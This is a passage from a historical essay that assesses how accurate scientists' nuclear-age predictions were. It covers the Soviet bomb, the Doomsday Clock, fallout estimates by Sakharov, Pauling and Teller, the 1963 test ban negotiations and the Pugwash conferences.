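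Secret information made some of the forecasts worse. Groves had arranged for an Anglo-American trust to buy up 97 per cent of the world's known uranium, and few people outside his circle knew of it. The CIA's analysts likewise trusted pre-war geological surveys that showed little good ore in Soviet territory. Early in 1947 an informant reported that a chemical works at Bitterfeld in East Germany was sending the Soviet Union 30 tons a month of very pure calcium, which is used to extract uranium metal. The whole United States produced three to five tons a year. The shipments were enough to make up to 60 tons of uranium metal a month, but the analysts ruled out a programme of that size because the known ore could not support it. The Soviet Union was already mining usable deposits in the Urals. Franck's group had avoided this mistake in June 1945, without any intelligence reports, by reasoning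 that so large a country probably had large reserves of uranium.

Espionage makes the forecasts harder to judge. Soviet agents inside the Manhattan Project, including Klaus Fuchs, passed on details of the bomb, and Gordin finds that none of the forecasters explicitly allowed for this. Bethe and Seitz were estimating how long a competent country would need by itself. If the stolen information saved the Soviet Union a year or two, an unaided test would have come in 1950 or 1951, and their estimate was nearly exact. If ore and factories limited the Soviet program and the spies saved little time, they were off by about two years. Espionage does not excuse Groves's forecast, because he wrote in a June 1948 article that the Soviet Union would have needed at least a decade even if the Americans had sent it complete blueprints on the day Japan surrendered.

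Most forecasters also did not define what they were predicting. Vandenberg's estimate of two years to "work out this atom science" might have meant understanding the physics, in which case he was not wrong. Others might have meant a working reactor, a first test or a stockpile. Gordin points out that people who said "five years" in 1945 were still saying it in 1947 and 1949. Their agreement was therefore weak evidence that any of them knew the date.

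### The arms race and the spread of weapons

The *Franck Report* predicted in June 1945 that, without an effective international agreement, a nuclear arms race would begin in earnest "not later than the morning after" the United States first revealed its bomb. It said other nations might then need three or four years to overcome the American head start, and eight or ten years to draw level if the United States kept working hard.

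Franck's group correctly predicted an arms race. The first Soviet atomic test came four years after Hiroshima, at the end of the shorter interval the group had forecast. But the group expected parity too soon. The Soviet Union tested a hydrogen bomb in 1953, within a year of the first American one, but its arsenal remained much smaller for at least another decade. The two governments did not sign treaties based on rough parity until 1972.

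The group also claimed that a surprise attack on Japan would start the race early, which nobody can check directly. Soviet physicists had begun work on a bomb in the middle of the war, and Stalin had spies at Los Alamos, so he would have known what the Americans had built even if they had never used it. An unused bomb might have alarmed him less than the destruction of a city did, but the decision not to use it would probably not have delayed the race for long.

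According to *The Spectator*, scientists after Hiroshima assumed that both halves of the world would own large numbers of bombs within fifteen years, perhaps less, and by 1960 both did. This is a recollection, not a forecast recorded at the time, so it deserves less weight than the *Franck Report*.

Forecasters were much less accurate about how many countries would acquire the bomb. In 1960 John F. Kennedy, then a presidential candidate, said that "ten, fifteen, twenty" countries might have a nuclear capacity by 1964 (quoted in Mueller, *Atomic Obsession*, 2010). In 1964 a high-level committee declared that the world was fast approaching a point of no return. Five countries had tested a bomb by the end of that year, and nine have nuclear weapons in 2026.

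Kennedy's word "capacity" may partly excuse him, because more countries could have built a bomb than did. Of the six that Bethe and Seitz considered, the Soviet Union tested a bomb in 1949, France in 1960 and China in 1964, while Sweden, Switzerland and Argentina never did. Physicists could estimate how long a determined country would take to build a bomb, but they had no special knowledge of which governments would be determined to build one. Mueller argues that most governments saw little advantage in a weapon that was expensive, hard to make and of little military use.

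### C. P. Snow and the date of nuclear war

Some scientists went further and predicted war. Einstein said that war was inevitable "as long as there are sovereign nations possessing great power", but he gave no date, so his prediction cannot be proved wrong.

In 1960 C. P. Snow, an English novelist who had trained as a scientist, called it a "certainty" that nuclear bombs would go off "within, at the most, ten years". Mueller quotes this without qualification in his preface, but later in the book he says the prediction depended on the arms race between the United States and the Soviet Union continuing and accelerating.

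After Snow made his prediction, no nuclear bomb went off in war or by accident by 1970, and none has since. Whether this refutes him depends on how one reads his condition. The two governments signed a treaty in 1963 that banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere, and a defender could say that the condition was then no longer met. But the treaty permitted underground tests and did not remove any weapons, and both sides went on building until each had more than 1,000 intercontinental missiles. If Snow meant the growth of arsenals, the condition held and the prediction was false. On either reading he had no basis for certainty, since his training did not equip him to predict how governments would behave in a crisis.

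Other predictions that gave a timeframe also failed. Around 1960, the nuclear strategist Herman Kahn doubted that the world would reach 2000, or perhaps even 1965, without a cataclysm unless people thought more seriously about strategy. In the early 1970s, a veteran of nuclear work said that people should expect an explosion to "kill a lot of people" every four or five years, which would have meant at least ten such explosions by now.

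Mueller wrote his book to argue that people worry too much about nuclear weapons, and he chose quotations that support this. The quotations show that some confident predictions were wrong, but not how often scientists were wrong or whether they did worse than others. The mistaken predictions he quotes include those of the diplomat Joseph Grew, who in 1945 thought a future war with the Soviet Union was as certain as anything in the world, and the political scientist Hans Morgenthau, who said in 1979 that nothing could prevent a third world war.

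### The Doomsday Clock

The *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* used a clock to express alarm without naming a date. The publication began as a mimeographed newsletter, and for its first magazine cover, in June 1947, the artist Martyl Langsdorf drew a clock set at seven minutes to midnight. She chose that position because it looked good to her eye, according to the University of Chicago's *The Doomsday Clock, explained*. Every later setting is therefore relative to an arbitrary starting point.

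Eugene Rabinowitch, the *Bulletin*'s editor, decided when to move the Clock's hands until he died in 1973. He talked with scientists and policy experts in many countries and explained his reasons in the magazine. The *Bulletin*'s Science and Security Board, 18 experts in fields such as nuclear science, diplomacy and military history, now sets the Clock. It meets twice a year, consults colleagues and a Board of Sponsors that includes eight Nobel laureates, and announces the setting each January. It decides by discussion and publishes no formula or probability.

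| Year | Time to midnight | Main reasons |
|---|---|---|
| 1947 | 7 minutes | First cover |
| 1949 | 3 minutes | Soviet atomic test |
| 1953 | 2 minutes | American and Soviet hydrogen bomb tests |
| 1960 | 7 minutes | Superpowers avoid direct confrontation; scientific contacts grow |
| 1963 | 12 minutes | Ban on atmospheric tests |
| 1968 | 7 minutes | Regional wars; French and Chinese bombs |
| 1972 | 12 minutes | Limits on missile launchers and missile defence |
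| 1984 | 3 minutes | Near-collapse of talks between the superpowers |
| 1991 | 17 minutes | End of the Cold War and deep cuts in strategic weapons |
| 2007 | 5 minutes | North Korean test; climate change added |
| 2018 | 2 minutes | Nuclear tension, climate change and disinformation |
| 2020 | 100 seconds | Decline of arms control, climate change and information warfare |
| 2023 | 90 seconds | War in Ukraine |
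| 2026 | 85 seconds | Great-power rivalry and failures of leadership |

Until 2007, midnight on the Clock meant nuclear war. The board then added climate change, and later "disruptive technologies". In the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *It is now 85 seconds to midnight* (2026), the board says it is concerned about AI because the United States, Russia and China are building it into their armed forces, and because it might help someone design a new pathogen and could spread disinformation that makes other threats harder to discuss. Because the Clock now covers more than nuclear war, 85 seconds in 2026 is not directly comparable with two minutes in 1953. Rachel Bronson, a former director of the *Bulletin*, concedes that the meaning of midnight is less clear for climate change, whose effects may take years to appear.

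The Clock stayed at seven minutes to midnight throughout the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962. President Kennedy later put the odds of all-out war at "somewhere between one out of three, and even", as quoted in UnHerd's *It's time for the doom mongers to clock off* (2020). The crisis lasted less than two weeks, and Rabinowitch wanted the Clock to reflect basic changes in a continuous danger, not the ups and downs of international politics. Discover's *The Doomsday Clock in Fiction and Reality* explains that the crisis affected the Clock indirectly, because it led to the treaty for which the *Bulletin* moved the hand back the following year.

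Critics say the episode proves that the Clock is useless as a measure. The psychologist Steven Pinker, who calls it a political stunt, points out that it was farther from midnight in 1962 than in 2007, a much calmer year. The *Bulletin* answered this kind of criticism in an FAQ that Transcend reposted, saying that the Clock "is not a forecasting tool" and that the board studies past events and existing trends.

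That answer fits some of the *Bulletin*'s statements but not others. In 1949, with the clock at three minutes to midnight, the editors told Americans that they were not predicting imminent doom. But the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *The Doomsday Clock Through Time* reprints the 1953 announcement that after "only a few more swings of the pendulum" atomic explosions would strike midnight for Western civilization. In 2017 the board repeated an earlier warning that the probability of global catastrophe was "very high". In 2020 it said the world was more dangerous than it had ever been, even at the height of the Cold War. These are claims about probability, but they give no number or period that would let anyone check them.

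The Clock is best understood as a summary of expert opinion about where events are heading, in a form that newspapers will print. It has followed treaties and political tension more closely than the number of weapons. The hand moved back five minutes in 1963, while both arsenals were growing. Public attention followed a similar pattern. Mueller counts more than 400 American magazine articles a year on nuclear subjects from 1961 to 1963, and about 120 in 1967.

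### What eighty years without nuclear war can show

The absence of nuclear war since 1945 does not prove that the warnings were exaggerated. A short calculation shows how strong the evidence is. Suppose that the probability of nuclear war, *p*, is the same every year and that each year is independent of the others. The probability of getting through *n* years without a nuclear war is then (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

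| Yearly risk | Probability of 80 years without war | Probability of war in the next 80 years |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.92 | 8% |
| 1% | 0.45 | 55% |
| 10% | 0.0002 | More than 99.9% |

Eighty years without nuclear war would be extremely unlikely if the yearly risk had been 10 per cent, but unsurprising if it had been 1 per cent or 0.1 per cent. Someone who began by thinking the three risks equally likely should now give about 67 per cent to the lowest, 33 per cent to the middle one and almost nothing to the highest. The record only about doubles the odds of a 0.1 per cent risk relative to a 1 per cent risk. The difference between those two matters a great deal, because nuclear war within a lifetime is unlikely at 0.1 per cent a year and more likely than not at 1 per cent.

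The calculation also gives a rough upper limit on the annual risk. If the risk were a constant 3.7 per cent a year, the chance of eighty years without war would be about one in twenty, so a much higher constant risk is hard to believe.

But the risk has surely varied. Suppose it was 10 per cent a year for one bad decade and 0.1 per cent a year for the other seventy years. The chance of no war would then be about 0.33, so avoiding one would not have taken remarkable luck. The record is therefore strong evidence that the risk was not high every year, but weak evidence that it was never high. It cannot refute Kennedy's estimate for October 1962, because a crisis with even odds of disaster would still end safely half the time.

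Because Snow said "certainty", one decade without an explosion was enough to refute his prediction, provided that his condition held. If he had said that the risk was 10 per cent a year, the same arithmetic would have given such a decade a probability of 0.35, and nobody could have called him refuted in 1970.

### Warnings that may prevent what they predict

A defender of the scientists can reply that a warning is meant to prevent what it predicts. If governments signed treaties, improved their control of weapons or behaved more carefully because scientists had frightened them, the absence of war is partly the scientists' achievement. This argument could apply to predictions about war and the spread of weapons, which depended on decisions that a warning might change. It does not apply to the forecasts of the Soviet bomb, since nothing American physicists said could have slowed Stalin's project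 much. Those forecasts therefore remain the fairest test of the scientists' technical judgement.

The argument that a warning helped prevent war can excuse any failed prediction, since it lets forecasters claim success whether or not war comes. To make the claim testable, they would have to say beforehand what they expected to happen if governments acted on the warning and if they did not. Snow partly did this by stating a condition, but he did not say how much safer the world would be if that condition was not met.

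Historians would then need documents showing that officials changed a policy because of the warning, and evidence that the change reduced the danger. They would also have to rule out other explanations for the peace, and Mueller offers several. He thinks the Soviet Union did not want another major war, and leaders on both sides remembered the last one. Military planners who considered using nuclear weapons in Korea, Vietnam and the 1991 Gulf War had trouble finding suitable targets. General Colin Powell's study for the Gulf War concluded that seriously damaging one armoured division dispersed in the desert would take a considerable number of small nuclear weapons.

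Comparing cases would help to separate these explanations. Sweden and Switzerland were on Bethe and Seitz's list of possible nuclear states but never built the bomb. Their government records could show whether fear of a nuclear-armed world influenced that choice or whether cost and military doubts were enough. Cases in which governments ignored the warnings are just as useful. Scientists urged the superpowers to stop enlarging their arsenals, but they kept doing so for decades. Nuclear war still did not follow, and in this case the reason cannot be that scientists changed policy.

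## Radioactive fallout and the 1963 test ban

The American hydrogen bomb test Bravo, on 1 March 1954, yielded 15 megatons, when its planners had expected about 6. Its fallout hit a Japanese fishing boat, the *Lucky Dragon*, which had 23 crewmen and was 14 miles outside the area the US Navy had closed. According to the National Security Archive's *60th Anniversary of Castle BRAVO Nuclear Test* (2014), later research put the crew's exposure at 290 roentgens, when the limit for AEC staff was 3.9. The roentgen is a unit of radiation exposure, and receiving 400 or 500 at once kills about half of people. One crewman, Aikichi Kuboyama, died that September.

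The government had planned to keep the test quiet, but the boat's return to port made it world news. American officials refused, for security reasons, to tell Japanese doctors what the ash contained, and the embassy in Tokyo asked whether any of the fishermen had communist connections. Japanese scientists checked tuna for radiation. The historian Toshihiro Higuchi told the magazine Distillations that Bravo made people realise they "could encounter the contamination through our food, our water, and our air".

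India's prime minister, Jawaharlal Nehru, called for a "standstill agreement" on testing. The American Joint Chiefs of Staff rejected the idea within weeks because they expected the Soviet Union to use a pause to catch up with the United States.

### How fallout reaches people

Strontium-90 forms when uranium or plutonium nuclei split. It has a half-life of about 28 years, so much of it survives the descent from the stratosphere but still decays fast enough to do harm within a lifetime. Because it chemically resembles calcium, plants take it up from the soil, cows eat the plants, and people who drink the milk absorb it into their bones, where its radiation can cause bone cancer and leukaemia.

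Living things filter out some of the strontium as it passes from soil to people. In *Our Nuclear Future*, Teller and Latter (1958) estimated that the ratio of strontium to calcium falls by a factor of 1.4 from soil to plants, 7 from plants to milk, and about 2 from milk to people, or about 20 overall. Young children received the most because they were growing new bone. In the northern United States, their bones received about 0.002 roentgens a year from strontium-90, compared with 0.0003 for adults.

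Fission and fusion bombs both release neutrons. When a nitrogen nucleus in the air absorbs one, it emits a proton and becomes carbon-14. The carbon-14 enters carbon dioxide, then plants, then people. Its half-life is about 5,700 years, so the dose in any one lifetime is tiny, but hundreds of generations will receive it.

### Sakharov's estimate

Andrei Sakharov helped design the Soviet hydrogen bomb and then tried to calculate what testing it would do to people. *Radioactive Carbon from Nuclear Explosions and Nonthreshold Biological Effects* (Sakharov, 1958) starts from the number of neutrons that a one-megaton explosion releases. These neutrons make carbon-14, as cosmic rays do naturally, so Sakharov used measurements of the natural supply to work out the dose that the bomb's carbon-14 would eventually give each person. He could then estimate the total harm by multiplication.

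| Step | Figure for one megaton |
|---|---|
| Carbon-14 dose per person | 0.00075 roentgens |
| Future world population | 30 billion |
| Total dose (the product of these) | 22.5 million person-roentgens |
| Cases of serious harm per roentgen | 0.0003 |
| Victims of carbon-14 | About 6,750 (Sakharov gives 6,600) |
| Victims after adding half again for strontium and caesium | About 10,000 |

The carbon-14 cases would occur over some 8,000 years. About a third would be hereditary diseases and the rest cancers, weakened immunity and other damage, so the total includes people harmed as well as people killed. Sakharov calculated 500,000 victims by putting all testing up to then at 50 megatons, but the true yield was already about 95 megatons.

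The calculation assumes that harm is proportional to dose down to zero. If so, a thousandth of a roentgen to each of a billion people does as much harm as one roentgen to each of a million. Sakharov justified this assumption for hereditary damage by arguing that a single ionisation can change a gene. But if doses below some threshold are harmless, the number of victims could be far smaller, or even zero.

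Later official figures give a similar total. Von Hippel (2022) explains in *The Long-Term Global Health Burden from Nuclear Weapon Test Explosions* that a United Nations scientific committee put the carbon-14 dose from all atmospheric tests, which eventually totaled 440 megatons, at 26 million person-sieverts. A sievert is roughly 100 roentgens. In 2006 the US National Academies estimated between 0.05 and 0.2 cancers per sievert, about half of them fatal. Multiplying the dose by these rates gives 1.3 to 5.2 million cancers, or about 3,000 to 12,000 per megaton, a range that includes Sakharov's 6,600.

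The agreement is partly luck, because Sakharov assumed three times as many people as the UN committee did but a cancer risk that was several times too low. His emphasis on hereditary disease has held up less well, since studies of the survivors of Hiroshima and Nagasaki have not demonstrated genetic harm. The agreement also does not confirm that small doses are harmful, because both estimates assume that harm is proportional to dose. Researchers cannot test this assumption by counting cases, because any cancers caused by fallout would be undetectable among the far larger number with other causes.

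### Pauling, Commoner and the President's advisers

Linus Pauling published a similar estimate in *Science* a few months after Sakharov. He calculated that carbon-14 from 30 megatons of tests would cause 55,000 children to be born with gross physical or mental defects. By then he was the best-known scientific opponent of testing. In 1957 he had started an appeal for a complete ban. According to the Arms Control Association's *Physicists Built the Bomb, Urged Restraint Too*, 2,000 American scientists signed it within two weeks, though that account wrongly counts Einstein, who had died in 1955, among them. The appeal showed that concern was widespread among scientists, but the signers had not necessarily studied radiation.

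Pauling called testing a crime against future generations. He sued the government unsuccessfully to stop it and appeared as an expert witness for people who blamed illnesses on fallout. When the Senate subcommittee questioned him in 1960, he refused to name those who had helped him collect signatures. On 28 April 1962 he picketed the White House against the resumption of atmospheric tests. *Out of the Nuclear Shadow* (2015) recounts that he protested again the next day, then went inside for President Kennedy's dinner for Nobel Prize winners.

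Barry Commoner's St. Louis committee stayed non-partisan by giving parents facts about fallout and taking no position on whether testing should stop. Its best-known project, the baby-tooth survey, collected children's shed teeth and measured the strontium-90 in them. Teeth take up strontium as they form, so a baby tooth shows how much reached a child early in life, and parents could supply one without a medical procedure.

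Teller and Latter had already printed a graph in 1958 that showed strontium-90 building up in young children's bones, so the survey was not the first to show that it was reaching them. But the survey gave parents a measurement of their own children from a source other than the AEC, which denied that testing harmed health. It also helped focus public attention on strontium-90, although Pauling and Sakharov thought that carbon-14 would do more damage in the long run. Strontium-90 was easier to detect because none of it occurs naturally, whereas the tests added only about 2 per cent to the world's natural carbon-14.

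The scientists of the President's Science Advisory Committee (PSAC) made a different argument, based on military advantage. *The Making of the Limited Test Ban Treaty, 1958-1963* (Burr and Montford, 2003) describes the March 1958 report of a secret panel on a test ban, chaired by Hans Bethe. The panel advised that by the end of the year the United States should be ahead of the Soviet Union in nearly every weight class of weapon, so a ban would preserve its lead. It also thought monitoring stations, inspections and overflights could verify a ban, but acknowledged that small underground tests were hard to detect.

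President Eisenhower had been interested in a moratorium since 1954 but was reluctant to overrule the AEC. PSAC gave him technical grounds for doing so. That November, Bethe privately told Christian Herter, the acting Secretary of State, that the country already had weapons of "every type in every yield". George Kistiakowsky, Eisenhower's second science adviser, and Jerome Wiesner, who advised Kennedy, continued to press for a ban from inside the White House.

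Sakharov also lobbied within the Soviet government, arguing to its leader, Nikita Khrushchev, that some of the large tests planned for the following years were unnecessary. Khrushchev replied that he would be "a jellyfish" if he listened to people like Sakharov.

### Edward Teller's case against a ban

Teller, who directed the Livermore weapons laboratory from 1958, was the most prominent scientist opposed to a test ban. In *Our Nuclear Future*, he and the physicist Albert Latter argued that the danger from fallout was too small to justify stopping tests. They called the assumption that harm is proportional to dose plausible but "by no means proven". Using it anyway, they estimated about 200 cases of leukaemia or bone cancer for every megaton of fission, though the true figure might be a thousand or more, or zero. Their estimate was much lower than Sakharov's partly because it left out carbon-14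 and counted only those two diseases.

They said that a lifetime's fallout at the current level would shorten the average life by one or two days, about as much as being an ounce overweight or smoking one cigarette every two months. Fallout, they argued, added less radiation than moving from sea level to Denver, where cosmic rays are stronger, yet Denver had less leukaemia than San Francisco or New Orleans. They admitted that other differences between the cities might explain this.

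Critics could accept these averages and still object that if each of the 2.5 billion people then alive lost one day, the total would be nearly seven million years of life. They could also object that, unlike smokers, people in neutral countries and people not yet born had not chosen their risk. Sakharov responded to the comparison with natural radiation by noting that two world wars had added less than 10 per cent to the century's death rate, yet this did not make war normal.

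Teller next argued that more testing would produce "clean" bombs, which would get almost all their energy from fusion and so make very little strontium-90. He and Ernest Lawrence made this case to Eisenhower in a 40-minute meeting in June 1957, described in Brotherhood of the Bomb's *Notes for Chapter Nineteen*. Jackson, a politician, said after visiting Livermore that its scientists hoped to make the weapons "almost like Ivory Soap, but not quite". Von Hippel credits Teller with turning Eisenhower against a ban for a time.

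The Soviet physicist O. I. Leipunskii replied that fusion also releases neutrons, which make carbon-14. Sakharov calculated that fusion and fission bombs release almost the same number of neutrons for a given yield. By his figures, carbon-14 caused two-thirds of the total harm, so even a perfectly clean bomb would do two-thirds as much damage as an ordinary one. This was a strong argument against clean bombs as a remedy for test fallout, but it did not address Teller and Latter's further point that clean weapons would kill fewer civilians downwind in a war.

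Teller also held that the Soviet Union could cheat. A bomb packed tightly in rock crushes the rock around it and sends out a strong seismic wave. If it explodes in a large enough cavity, the hot gas expands first and pushes more gently on the walls, so the wave is much weaker. In September 1958 Teller spoke of reducing the signal by a factor of three or even ten, while Carson Mark of Los Alamos doubted that underground tests could be concealed. An American experiment in a salt cavity in 1966 showed that Teller was right about the physics, weakening the signal about seventyfold.

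Hiding a test was harder in practice, because someone would first have to dig the cavity. In 1959 the director of the CIA thought intelligence could detect the earth-moving fairly easily. Herter and others also thought a ban could work without perfect detection if the risk of exposure was high enough to deter cheating. Teller and Latter had little faith in this and compared a ban to Prohibition, which honest people obeyed but bootleggers did not.

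The testing moratorium that began in 1958 ended in September 1961, when the Soviet Union openly began setting off huge explosions in the atmosphere. Teller later cited this in *A ban on testing* to support his doubts, although he had predicted secret tests.

The treaty that came before the Senate in 1963 allowed underground tests, so the argument about hidden cavities no longer applied. Teller had asked for such an exception in 1958, but he still opposed the treaty, now mainly because he thought the United States was falling behind in missile defence and needed atmospheric tests to catch up. He argued this in his testimony and in a radio interview on 1 September 1963, which Past Daily's *Dr. Edward Teller* summarises. A senator told his colleagues that every witness except Teller thought the treaty's advantages outweighed its risks (*Nuclear Test Ban Treaty* (1963)).

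Teller kept his standing with supporters of nuclear weapons and returned to missile defence in the 1980s. But his dispute with Bethe harmed both men. In the early 1960s, Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Scientists, Politics, and the Bomb* called the dispute the classic example of scientific opinion that was honest but based on political judgment.

### The dispute over inspections

In the summer of 1958, experts from East and West met in Geneva to decide whether a ban could be verified. They concluded that about 170 control posts could detect atmospheric explosions down to one kiloton and 90 per cent of underground explosions down to five kilotons. On 22 August, the day after they finished, Eisenhower offered to suspend testing. The timing is good evidence that their findings influenced him. The moratorium began that autumn.

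A few months later, however, scientific advice weakened the case for a test ban. Air Force analysts studied new underground tests and concluded that far more earthquakes would look like explosions than the Geneva experts had thought. PSAC, whose members wanted a ban, announced this finding on 5 January 1959, and Soviet negotiators protested. The analysts had greatly overestimated the number of small Soviet earthquakes, but their work was so secret that the mistake took several years to come to light.

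Seismometers could not always distinguish an earthquake from an explosion, so the Americans wanted to send inspectors to suspicious sites. The two sides argued for years about how many visits to allow.

| Period | American figure per year | Soviet figure per year |
|---|---|---|
| Mid-1959 | Officials discuss 100 | "No large number" |
| Early 1960s | 20 | Usually 3 |
| Late 1961 | 20 | None |
| End of 1962 to early 1963 | 8 to 10, though Kennedy would consider 5 or 6 | 2 or 3 |

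The American figure of 20 came from a plan to inspect a fifth of the unidentified seismic events on Soviet territory, which implies about 100 events a year. If inspectors chose events at random and a country carried out five secret tests, 20 inspections would give a 67 per cent chance of visiting the site of at least one test. Eight inspections would give a 34 per cent chance, and three would give 14 per cent. Good intelligence would raise all these figures, as would a lower and more accurate count of earthquakes. The remaining gap between eight and three mattered, but neither number would have made detection certain or impossible.

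Better seismology could not remove Khrushchev's reasons for disliking inspection. He suspected the inspectors of being spies and wrote in his memoirs that they would have discovered how weak the Soviet Union was. American officials did see inspection partly as a way to open up Soviet society.

At a Pugwash meeting in 1962, American and Soviet scientists proposed reducing the need for on-site inspections by placing "black boxes" on Soviet soil. These would record earth tremors automatically, without foreign staff, and tamper-proof seals would let the other side trust the records. The Soviet government took up the idea of automatic stations later that year, but the Americans still wanted more inspections than the Soviets would accept.

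Informal contacts between the two sides also caused confusion. Wiesner and an American ambassador had each discussed the number of inspections with Soviet counterparts, and Khrushchev came to believe that the United States would accept three. In April 1963 he complained to Norman Cousins, an American magazine editor who carried messages between him and Kennedy, that he had persuaded his ministers to accept three and the Americans had then demanded eight.

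### What produced the treaty

The negotiators avoided the dispute by leaving underground tests out of the treaty. Governments could detect explosions in the air, under water or in space without visiting each other's territory. The United States had proposed such a limited ban in 1959, 1961 and 1962, but Khrushchev rejected it until the late spring of 1963. Britain, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed on a text in July and signed it in Moscow on 5 August.

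Public alarm is the cause best supported by documents. At a meeting in May 1954, Eisenhower favoured a moratorium because "everybody seems to think that we're skunks, saber-rattlers and warmongers". In 1958 his Secretary of State, John Foster Dulles, asked whether better weapons were worth the country's "moral isolation". Both men gave world opinion as a reason before the decisions were made, and they worried more about America's reputation than about estimates of cancer. The Bravo test had created much of this alarm without help from campaigners, but scientists sustained it by measuring fallout and contradicting the AEC.

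Alarm over fallout was not enough to produce a treaty, however. The two superpowers exploded 264 megatons in 1961 and 1962, after years of protest. The Cuban missile crisis of October 1962 made Kennedy and Khrushchev more eager for an agreement. Kennedy also wanted to slow the spread of nuclear weapons, especially to China, and Khrushchev had reason to isolate China because he was quarrelling with it. These motives, which owed little to the scientists' campaigns, help explain why a treaty came in 1963.

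Cousins urged Kennedy to make a conciliatory gesture, and in June 1963 Kennedy gave a speech at American University that Khrushchev called the best by any president since Roosevelt. But the two governments had other secret channels, and Kennedy had wanted a test ban before Cousins became involved. Cousins probably affected the tone and timing of Kennedy's final approach more than the decision to make it.

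The evidence that Pugwash influenced the treaty is weaker than its reputation suggests. British Pugwash says the black-box meeting and later discussions did so, but the treaty contains neither black boxes nor inspections. Karnofsky (2019), in *History of Philanthropy Literature Review*, reports that historians associate Pugwash with the treaty and that people closely involved in the negotiations credited it, though he had not examined a detailed case. Kraft, Nehring and Sachse (2018), in *Scientists, Transnational Networks, and the Complexity of Nuclear Histories*, caution that little is known about the impact of such groups. Pugwash may well have helped each side's scientists understand the other's objections, even while a Senate subcommittee was attacking it as a tool of Soviet propaganda.

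Sakharov had a more direct connection with the final terms, since he urged Soviet officials to accept a ban that exempted underground tests. Von Hippel, who relies on Sakharov's memoirs, says the leadership listened this time. But the Americans had already proposed such a ban to Moscow, so Sakharov's advice may have made it easier to accept without being decisive.

Presidential advisers probably had their greatest effect in 1958, when Bethe's panel and the Geneva experts made a moratorium seem technically sound. Without them, the AEC might have held Eisenhower back for longer, and Kennedy would have had fewer years of negotiation to build on. Bravo would have caused protests even without scientific advocates, but the AEC could have dismissed the protests more easily.

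### Testing moves underground

The Senate approved the treaty by 80 votes to 19 on 24 September 1963. The Joint Chiefs had supported it on conditions that included continued testing. The Federation of American Scientists' *Senate Approves Test Ban* (1963) reported that more than 90 other countries had already signed.

The treaty ended atmospheric testing by the three countries that had done most of it. France and China did not sign, and their later atmospheric tests, the last in 1980, added about 31 megatons. If the other three had continued at even a tenth of their pace in 1961 and 1962, they would have exploded about 13 megatons a year. By Sakharov's figures, each year of such testing would eventually have harmed some 130,000 people.

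The treaty did much less to slow the arms race. Underground testing became routine, and the superpowers went on developing new warheads. China tested its first bomb in October 1964. *The Role of Scientists in Reducing Nuclear Threats* (von Hippel, 2025) calls the treaty "an environmental, not an arms-control Treaty". That is a fair description of its results, though Kennedy had hoped for more. The treaty also removed the danger that had brought parents into the campaign. Scientists who wanted to stop the remaining tests now had to argue about weapons and verification, and governments did not sign a comprehensive ban until 1996.

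## Pugwash and its dealings with the Soviet and American governments

The Pugwash scientists who proposed automatic seismic stations in 1962 needed governments to listen to them, and both superpowers tried to use the organisation. The Soviet Communist Party chose the Soviet delegates and told them what to argue. American officials quietly briefed some American participants and complained when conference statements criticised the United States.

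### From the manifesto to the first conference

On 9 July 1955 Bertrand Russell read out a statement in London warning that the hydrogen bomb had put humanity in "universal peril". Eleven people, nine of them Nobel laureates, had signed the statement, which became known as the Russell-Einstein Manifesto. It asked governments to settle their disputes peacefully and called on scientists to meet and discuss the danger.

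Only one signatory of the manifesto, the Polish physicist Leopold Infeld, came from the Soviet bloc. Russell had also sent a draft to the Soviet physicist Dmitrii Skobel'tsyn. According to Lüscher's chapter in Kraft and Sachse, the Party's leaders approved Skobel'tsyn's reply, in which he was cautiously favourable but asked for a meeting to edit the text. Russell published the manifesto without holding that meeting, which may be why no Soviet scientist signed.

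The organisers worried early on about looking like communists. The French physicist Frédéric Joliot-Curie, who helped start the project, was a communist and president of the World Peace Council, which followed Moscow's direction. Another organiser, the physicist Eric Burhop, stepped back because he feared his left-wing views would damage Pugwash's reputation.

In October 1956 Russell met Aleksandr Topchiev, a chemist and vice-president of the Soviet Academy of Sciences, in the Welsh village of Chirk. Russell explained that participants would meet as scientists, avoid disputed political questions and pass only unanimous resolutions. He also asked about the uprising in Hungary, which had begun two days earlier. Topchiev said he could hardly give a correct account, because he had no Soviet newspapers and the English ones contradicted each other.

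The organisers had planned to meet in India in January 1957 but dropped the plan after the Suez crisis. They accepted an offer from Cyrus Eaton, a Canadian-American businessman who had made his fortune in railways, steel and coal. He paid for the meeting and hosted it at his estate in Pugwash that July.

Pugwash conferences were by invitation only. A small Continuing Committee chose the participants, often on a colleague's recommendation, and expected them to pass useful ideas quietly to officials at home. It tried to include Western scientists from both the left and the right, and some with government connections, partly to answer the charge of bias. By 1967 about 430 scientists had attended at least one conference.

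### Instructions from Moscow

Lüscher (2020), in *Party, Peers, Publicity*, finds that the Academy's leadership usually issued directives to the Soviet delegates before each conference. The Party also approved the delegation. Three Soviet scientists went to the first meeting, so the usual count of four Soviet participants seems to include Vladimir Pavlichenko. He was officially Topchiev's translator and aide, but he also monitored the meeting for the KGB.

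Under the twelve-page directives for the second conference, at Lac Beauport, Canada, in 1958, delegates were to press for a ban on nuclear weapons and tests, use the launch of Sputnik to convey the danger of war, and say that civilian nuclear installations were harmless. At Kitzbühel, Austria, later that year, they were to get the conference to condemn American and British military action in the Middle East. For the 1959 meeting at Baden, Austria, the Academy told them to demolish Western objections about detecting underground and high-altitude tests. This last instruction is the most damaging to Pugwash's claim of scientific neutrality, because it gave delegates the answer to a technical question before they had discussed it.

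The Party also used the conferences at home. In August 1957, after the first meeting, Foreign Minister Andrei Gromyko pointed out to the Central Committee that scientists abroad increasingly supported a test ban. The Committee ordered a press campaign and a large conference in Moscow. Within two weeks, 198 Soviet scientists had signed a statement supporting their government's proposal to suspend tests without inspections. *Pravda* and *Izvestiia* then printed articles by Topchiev and Skobel'tsyn that presented Soviet science and the Party as united. In September the chemist Nikolai Semenov told more than 2,000 scientists and scholars in Moscow that on atomic weapons the government "stands on the same point of view as we do".

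Moscow hosted the sixth conference in 1960. It made the front page of *Izvestiia*, but Petrova (2025) finds in *Пагуошская конференция 1960 года в Москве* that central press coverage was modest overall. The newspapers mainly reported Eaton's arrival and Pugwash's praise for Soviet successes in space. Petrova concludes that the government wanted foreign scientists to see its peaceful intentions for themselves and describe them at home.

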